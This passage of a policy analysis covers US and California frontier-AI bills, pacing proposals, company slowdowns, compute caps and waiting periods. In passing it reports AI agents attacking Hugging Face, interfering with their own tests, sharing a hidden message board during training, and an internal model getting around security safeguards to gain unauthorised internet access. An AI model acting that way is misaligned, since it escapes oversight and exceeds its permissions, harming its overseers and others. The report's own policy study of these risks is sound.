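With a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. California's deadline for reporting most incidents is weaker, at 15 days compared with 72 hours under the federal bill. But California applies its fullest duties to any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, even if the developer has spent less on AI than the federal bill's $1 billion threshold. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, companies would have to follow the strictest rule from each state, which is the patchwork they hoped to avoid. If courts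 compared whole laws, a state could lose a strong rule because the rest of its law was weak.

The floor would probably close the timing gap, since a state duty protects people better than a federal duty that has not started. It would also take away much of what Obernolte got from the June deal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the bill as introduced, three from each party. That is a more even split than the Kill Switch Act's, but some of the Republicans may have sponsored the bill for its single national standard. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations".

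The Senate is another obstacle. In September 2026, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs its Commerce Committee, blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Cruz will lose the chair in January because of the Democrats' victory, but the new Congress will have to start again on all of these bills.

### Can testing bear the weight?

Every proposal beyond simple disclosure assumes that someone can find out how dangerous a model is. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts this, pointing out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Under the framework it was reviewing, a government centre would have developed these methods later, together with the companies whose models would be evaluated.

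The problem is getting worse as models improve. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and tracks the length at which models succeed half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

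When a model beats everybody in the comparison, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. METR needs longer tasks to find out how much more the model can do, and somebody has to spend days or weeks on each one to provide a human score. If the trend continued for two years, the task length would double between six and seven times, to around 2,700 hours. One person would need more than a year of full-time work to complete one such task, and by then the model would be long out of date.

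Models can also interfere with the test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee in general.

A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much better evidence than one that finds none. This seriously weakens any system where a pass lets a model go ahead, including aviation-style licensing and Shah's conditional pause. Rules that don't depend on measuring ability are less affected, because inspectors can check whether a company guards its model files, follows its own procedures and reports incidents promptly, however capable the model is. Those checks are the most dependable parts of the FRONTIER Act. Its weakest part is the verifier's comparison of benefits and risks, which relies on the numbers that testers find hardest to supply.

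### Can an audit market be ready in time?

Supporters of independent verification accept much of this. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea of licensed verifiers and promotes it around the country. One of the people who devised it admits in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". Supporters reply that the science will develop faster if organisations are set up to do it, and that several states are already trying out the model through bills, studies and pilot schemes.

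Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that verifiers can change their methods as models change, while technical standards written into a statute soon go out of date. The bill requires officials to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. Some skilled evaluators already exist, such as METR and Redwood, which published their findings on the July break-in within weeks, although they were investigating after the fact.

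Incentives are a harder problem than skills. Companies would choose and hire their own verifiers, and with only about five customers in the market, a verifier that lost one might lose a fifth of its possible business. Bullock warns that Illinois's audit rules could lead to a race to the bottom for this reason, because only the fear of lawsuits would discourage verifiers from rubber-stamping. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of that fear by making licensed verifiers immune from suit except for wilful misconduct. Instead, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a good reason to record every doubt, but it works only if officials are willing to put one of the few verifiers out of business.

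The bill's timetable is slow. If it became law on March 1, 2027, officials would have until late August to write the licensing rules. Even if they licensed a verifier the day they finished the rules, the largest companies would have another year to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until early 2029. At the rate METR measured, models would by then handle tasks about 100 times as long as when the bill passed. Companies could hire verifiers sooner, and yearly compliance audits would begin in 2028, but the assessments of whether a model is safe enough would come last.

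The Under Secretary might never license a verifier. To do so, the Under Secretary must find that the verifier's methods are adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's standard. An official who agreed that the science is not ready might have to reject every applicant. An official who disliked regulation could do the same, and Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Companies would have no duty to hire a verifier until the first licence was granted, whereas Sanders's superintelligence bill keeps development paused until the new department is ready. Congress could reduce the problem by setting a fixed date for the first assessments and having government testers do them if no verifier has a licence.

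## Slowdowns by the AI companies and the case for pacing

If outside checks can't keep up with AI models, one remedy is to develop the models more slowly. Much of the support for this comes from the companies that would have to slow down, and critics disagree about whether to believe them.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

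*Pacing the Frontier* starts from the AI companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capabilities might improve faster than anyone can understand or control them, so society may need "the option to buy time". Nobody has that option today because the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist yet.

OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company believed the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". One signatory commented that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse.

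The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, has since defined pacing more exactly in *How to pace the US frontier*, as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability arrives in a given jurisdiction. The group also suggests starting with American regulation, although the international deal comes first in its Plan A scenario.

### Amodei's September essay

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down right away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars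 of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but he sees unreleased models.

Pacing in Amodei's sense does not halt training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals.
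2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

The steps need not happen in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others. The third step is especially awkward because, in the same essay, he asks Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

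Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Rohin Shah gave a similar reason in 2023 for preferring a later pause to an immediate one.

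### Five principles for a law

On November 30, Amodei followed up with an outline for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model.
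- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Officials could use a defined administrative process to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company. This goes further than Anthropic's own draft bill, which would have required the government to persuade a court first.

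Amodei also wants the federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, so that states could go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project supports the first three principles and the power to block models. But it would rather pace AI with a research compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing power that can be spent on developing frontier AI. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about which models to block. A cap would avoid some of those arguments, because an inspector can measure computing power more easily than whether safety has kept up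 with capability. Somebody would still have to decide which work counts as developing frontier AI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators would make it possible to check the rest of the plan. They would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff.

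The events at OpenAI show why evaluators need access to more than the finished model. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider who tested the finished models might never have learned about the board. Someone with access to the training records might have, though OpenAI's own employees had that access and missed it. Evaluators with inside access could also check whether a company was keeping a new model out of its research, which no outsider can see.

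Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assess its models and safety practices, and has begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House's voluntary accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. But as long as these arrangements are voluntary, a company can choose its evaluators and end their access. Bank supervisors are harder to remove because their authority comes from the law.

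### What a waiting period would do

Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod" for AI that improves itself, after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He does not object to companies using AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which they have long done. A waiting period would make a company keep using its older models for a while, but would not ban any particular kind of research.

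Suppose a company finishes a new model on March 1 but has to keep using the old one for research until April 30. If the new model would have made research 20 per cent faster, the company spends 60 days on work it could have done in 50, so it loses ten days. If the new model would have doubled the speed, the company loses 30 days. The delay matters more as AI does more of the research, and it recurs with each new model.

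In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress could accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

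The AI Futures Project's own estimates come from the same model and are similar. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians, and the range of possible outcomes is wide.

Even the longer figures fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, companies would have to wait nearly six months each time to delay superintelligence by a year. They would probably have to wait even longer, since in Gould and Bostock's results each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, so the law could eventually achieve a delay that long.

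The estimates also assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by upgrading its research model in many small steps, unless regulators compared each version with the last one that had completed the waiting period. A bill already introduced in California's legislature, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, includes a waiting period.

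### Why Amodei opposes a pause

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely.

A week later Amodei appeared to soften his position. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a pause on frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. He also doubted that such an agreement could last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He preferred a mix of national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation (training one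 model on the outputs of another).

The two statements are compatible. A verified freeze would remove the worry about authoritarian states, which is the strongest of his three reasons. It would still postpone the benefits of AI, so he has reason to want it to be temporary. But the condition is so hard to meet that, for now, it makes little practical difference whether he opposes a pause or supports one that includes China.

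Lifland's main disagreement with him is about how long alignment will take. If it needs only another year or two of work, the United States might be able to slow down alone and still keep its lead. The AI Futures Project thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. It favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

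Olle Häggström thinks that slowing down would not remove the danger. After the September essay, he compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) revises the proposed speed to 85. The comparison works if nobody can tell where the edge is and driving slowly doesn't help anyone find it. Amodei believes that going slower does help, because researchers learn from each new model how to make the next one safer.

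### What the companies have done

Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

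Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and attributes the difference to investor pressure to keep up in the race. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the automation of AI research, it would delay full automation by about two weeks.

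The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to safety and security work, and dozens had already moved.

OpenAI's pauses have followed security failures. In July, Axios reported that chief executive Sam Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).

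OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. An internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

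### Why a six-week delay might gain only three days

Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The group estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the delay, using its model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Anthropic has put off a training run but has not stopped its research. During the six weeks, its staff can keep using existing models to look for better algorithms, which the postponed run can then use. Joe Carlsmith cites a rate at which the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, six weeks of progress is equivalent to about 13 per cent more compute. The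 new model arrives late but should be somewhat better than it would have been in November, which makes up some of the lost time.

The six-week training delay also happens only once, while the 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model. The AI Futures Project therefore expects the wait to have a bigger effect if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland thinks the estimate of the training delay's effect is a little too low, but it would have to be ten times higher to reach even a month.

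Amodei and the AI Futures Project are measuring different things. A six-week delay could make Anthropic fall behind its rivals even if it hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic did with the time. The company says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which could make its next model harder to steal whenever dangerous capabilities arrive. It is hard to tell from the number alone how much safer the company is, since some of the issues may have been trivial.

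### Are the leaders writing the rules for everyone else?

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase to attack Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Noah (2026) makes the same charge from the left in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He wants AI regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

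Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time, was preparing to go public, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position benefits from rules that keep its competitors where they are. Karpf therefore takes Amodei's warnings as a reason to give people like him less power.

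Amodei replies that he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself either. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to do so. Some of his proposals would also hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. A waiting period that applies only to much stronger models would mainly affect whoever is ahead, and companies behind the frontier could use the time to catch up. Keeping liability and letting states pass stricter laws also don't obviously protect a market leader.

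The charge is stronger against other parts of the plan. A leading company can afford licensed tests and resident evaluators more easily than a new one can, so a law would need to exempt companies well behind the frontier. Export controls would directly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. There may be good security reasons for the controls, but Anthropic would profit from them even if there were none.

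*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly opposed a slowdown two days before Amodei's September essay. Nvidia sells AI chips, and a slowdown might reduce demand for them. Almost everyone with expert knowledge of frontier AI also has money at stake in it, so legislators would do better to judge the rules by their effects than by who proposed them.

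### Safety or money?

A more cynical explanation is that the companies want to slow down because they can't afford to keep racing. OpenAI's finances partly support this. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although the company says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) puts its third-quarter adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. An agreement to slow down would let OpenAI spend less on training without falling behind.

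The explanation fits Anthropic less well. Karpf says the company had two consecutive profitable quarters before Amodei first asked for a slowdown. It went public in November in a record-breaking debut. Its shares briefly fell below their initial price of $83, but nervous investors would normally want new products sooner, so delaying them would be an odd way to raise the share price.

Money also doesn't explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses, which were short and followed security failures. Stopping some training for two weeks saves little for a company losing more than $10 billion a quarter. Financial strain is a more plausible reason for wanting an industry-wide slowdown than for the pauses so far. If it is part of the motive, that is a reason to make any agreement binding, because a company that slows down to save money may speed up again when it raises more.

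### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree among themselves to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like exactly that. Researchers saw the problem early. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to stop together when a model fails a safety test, named antitrust law as an obstacle that its supporters would have to overcome. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions:

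- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- They hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires them to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The second and third are the riskiest under antitrust law because they depend on agreements between competitors. The fourth largely avoids this risk, since each company would be following the law rather than a deal with its rivals.

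The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the September essay the day it appeared. Six days later, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

The speed of the executives' replies helps the subscribers, but courts usually want evidence of an agreement, and praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of one. Anthropic and OpenAI then held back different kinds of work, at different times and for different reasons, which also helps their defence. A joint plan to slow down, with dates and limits, would be much harder to defend.

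Antitrust law may discourage the kind of cooperation most likely to work. A Lawfare article quotes a leading developer that expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to the article, uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages laboratories from working together on safety, and a coordinated pause is the clearest example. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman says safety work need not wait for one.

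A waiver would also carry risks, because companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could use the meetings to keep prices up or agree not to hire one another's staff. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety information companies may share, but it would not protect them from private lawsuits like the one the subscribers brought. Companies that want to agree on limits to the speed of training would therefore still be safer with a law.

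### Can voluntary steps bind a competitor?

The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin notes. Anthropic's commitments don't prevent Google from going further while Anthropic waits, and Anthropic can drop the 14-day rule at any time.

Part of Amodei's answer is what he calls a "race to the top". He tells recruits who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that are easy to adopt or that help attract staff. It is less likely to work for a delay, because a competitor that copies the delay gives up the advantage it has just gained.

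Amodei admits the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz doubts this trade-off is worthwhile. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in other companies adopting them if they also race harder towards superintelligence. He also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice mainly because they think it will help them get hired.

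Voluntary steps can still show that a rule is practical. If Anthropic follows a 14-day wait for a year while embedded evaluators watch, legislators will know more about how to define a new model, which research to exempt and how a company might cheat. But Anthropic chose 14 days although its chief executive recommends at least 60, which suggests that a company will limit how long it waits while its rivals don't have to wait at all.

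## California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

A law could make every leading company slow down at once. On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, state senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Its main provisions limit how fast companies can improve their models, although its name suggests a focus on control and parts of it require reports and outside checks. Becker's announcement was titled *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*.

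### Who is covered and what they would have to do

The bill's limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting both compute and pay. Becker said this would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, SB 27 has no revenue test, so it would cover a laboratory that met both thresholds without having sold anything.

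| Part of the bill | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | Use no more than a set percentage of compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research | April 1, 2027 |
| Waiting period | Keep a new frontier model out of frontier research for a set time | April 1, 2027 |
| State powers | Obey any further limits that California's Office of Emergency Services sets | July 2027 |
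| Independent verification | Have outsiders check the company's monthly reports | October 1, 2028 |

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

During the wait, a company could still train and test the new model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains frontier models. The wait starts at the last change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each small upgrade to a company's research model would therefore restart the wait, which closes one of the gaps in Amodei's version.

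The monthly "frontier visibility reports" would describe what a company's best models can do and how it divides its compute between research, safety and customers. They would also include employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work, because a company whose researchers suddenly become twice as productive may be close to automating their work.

The Office of Emergency Services, which mainly receives reports under SB 53, would become much more powerful. It would review the cap and the wait every three months, and could require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on reducing risk. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the office could intervene if AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads the bill as allowing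 "potentially full speed limits and even absolute limits on capability advancement". An absolute limit would pause development at that level of capability, so officials could use a pacing law to stop frontier development without another vote.

### A worked example

The effect of the cap and the wait depends on the missing numbers, so an example has to supply them. Assume the following:

- The company uses 64 per cent of its compute to make its models more capable. This is the figure in a sample disclosure by Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Its total compute stays the same.
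- The cap is 20 per cent and the wait is 90 days, the top of the range that Amodei suggested.
- Research doubles in speed when its compute quadruples, as in Gan's model.
- AI does most of the research, so each new model doubles its speed. Without limits, the next model would take 120 days.

The table shows how many days it would take to finish each of the next four models.

| Model | No limits | Cap only | Wait only | Both |
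|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 215 | 120 | 215 |
| Second | 180 | 322 | 225 | 367 |
| Third | 210 | 376 | 285 | 466 |
| Fourth | 225 | 402 | 330 | 519 |

The cap cuts research compute by a factor of 3.2, and the square root of 3.2 is about 1.8, so each model takes about 1.8 times as long to build, starting with the first. The wait doesn't delay the first model, because the company builds it with an older model that has already completed its waiting period. But after finishing the first model, the company has to keep using the older one for 90 days, so the second model takes 105 days instead of 60. By the fourth model, the wait triples the time needed, from 15 days to 45, while the cap alone would raise it only to 27.

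If people instead still do most of the research and each new model speeds it up by only 10 per cent, the wait delays each model by about eight days, while the cap still delays it by about three months. The cap therefore slows a company whether people or AI do its research, but the wait has little effect until AI does most of it.

One weakness of a percentage cap is that a company that buys more chips can use more of them for research. The example doesn't show this because it keeps total compute fixed. If the company's total compute doubled every year, its research compute would return to the original amount after about 20 months. Its research would still be slower than without the cap, but officials would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research compute steady.

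Under the cap, companies could use the chips freed from research to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, cutting research to about 20 per cent of compute lets the share that serves customers rise from 19 to 51 per cent. If companies can find the customers, this makes a cap easier for them to accept than a halt and gives them money to buy more chips.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of runaway self-improvement, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more lasting.

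Even people who want to slow down disagree about which tool is better. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather block internal use of new models than move compute away from research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by two AI Futures Project researchers, rates caps as about equal or slightly better, and rates combining the two, as SB 27 does, as ideal.

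### Ways around the limits

*Analyzing SB 27* comes from the same group, which wants the bill to pass and has advised the Secure AI Project, one of the organisations sponsoring it. This makes the paper's long list of the bill's weaknesses more persuasive, since the group has no reason to exaggerate them.

Lifland and colleagues worry most that the cap and the wait cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models and use each one as soon as it was ready. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new small model to beat the older, larger models that the company could use after waiting several months.

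Whether they are right depends on how fast that improvement is. Suppose the older model took 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Carlsmith's source found, a model trained with a tenth as much compute would match it about 27 months later. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, a 60-fold saving each year, matching it would take just under seven months. On these figures, the exemption would do little harm to a 90-day wait but could undermine a one-year wait. Small models can also learn from the outputs of large ones, which might shorten both times. The group recommends removing or revising the exemption, and there is little reason to keep it, because the $1 billion spending test already protects small companies.

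The spending test has a similar problem because it counts only research on models above the same threshold. A company that moved enough of its work to smaller models could bring its counted spending below $1 billion and escape the cap altogether.

Companies could also manipulate how they count compute. The bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second when they use less precise numbers. Suppose a company uses half of its identical chips for research at high precision and the other half to serve customers at low precision. Research takes up 50 per cent of the chips but only 33 per cent of the operations, and the company could report the lower figure without changing how it uses its chips. Companies with several types of chip would have even more room to do this.

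In the longer version of the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies log each job's GPU-hours (the hours each chip is in use), chip type, model and purpose. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 20 per cent for research might be using 26 per cent.

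Outsourcing is harder to prevent. A developer could sell access to a new model during the waiting period, so a start-up could use it for AI research while the developer's own researchers were still waiting. The start-up's compute would not count towards the developer's cap, and the developer could get much of the benefit by hiring the start-up's staff or buying its results. The ban on using a new model's output might cover some of this, but an investigator would have to trace an idea back to the model that produced it. Making customers wait too would prevent this kind of outsourcing, but it would also delay every useful product built on the model.

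### Late checks and blank penalties

Companies would have to obey the cap from April 2027, but independent verification of their compute reports would not begin until October 2028. In those 18 months, the regulator would have no power to audit them itself. Becker's office has not yet settled what independent evaluation would cost.

The wait and the cap both depend on these checks. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An inspector who knows only which models a company officially uses for research cannot tell what is running on the rest of its machines. For the first year and a half, then, the state would depend on whistleblowers and companies' honesty. The simplest fix would be to start verification at the same time as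 the cap, even if the first audits were crude.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, through court orders and fines. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion. A company might well pay that to stay ahead. But if legislators set the percentage at 0.1 per cent, the maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $50 million a day, which few companies would be willing to pay for long.

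Lifland and colleagues also note that the bill has no criminal penalties, unlike Sanders's superintelligence ban. Criminal penalties would be hard to justify while the rules are this vague. For example, it is unclear whether an engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in training code is "materially" improving a training process. Court orders suit such a law better, because a judge can specify what must stop before anyone is punished for continuing.

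### Is the slowdown big enough, and soon enough?

The AI Futures Project hopes the bill could gain a year or so, but calls that quite optimistic. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will outperform the best human researchers by May 2027, a month after the limits are due to start. The rest of the team expects this to happen later in 2027.

The April date is optimistic. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on January 4, which leaves legislators less than three months. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. Without that vote, the limits would probably start in January 2028 at the earliest. By the group's forecasts, that could be too late to slow the step from human to automated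 research, though the limits would still slow whatever came next.

The missing numbers matter just as much. On the worked example's assumptions, a 60 per cent cap would slow research by only about 3 per cent, while a 5 per cent cap would make it take more than three and a half times as long. Supporters and opponents can't yet know whether the cap would barely slow research or come close to pausing it.

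### The other bills introduced that day

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, alongside SB 27. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by lowering its threshold to 10^25 FLOP and requiring companies to address severe risks, including recursive self-improvement, before they use a model internally. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Companies could not pick lenient evaluators because the state would choose them. The Office of Emergency Services could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If both bills passed, AB 1's evaluators might be able to check SB 27's limits before October 2028, depending on when they got access.

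State senator Jerry McNerney, another Bay Area Democrat, proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI as part of a package of bills (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). California's legislators can therefore compare a pause, a speed limit and stricter oversight in the same session.

### Supporters and opponents

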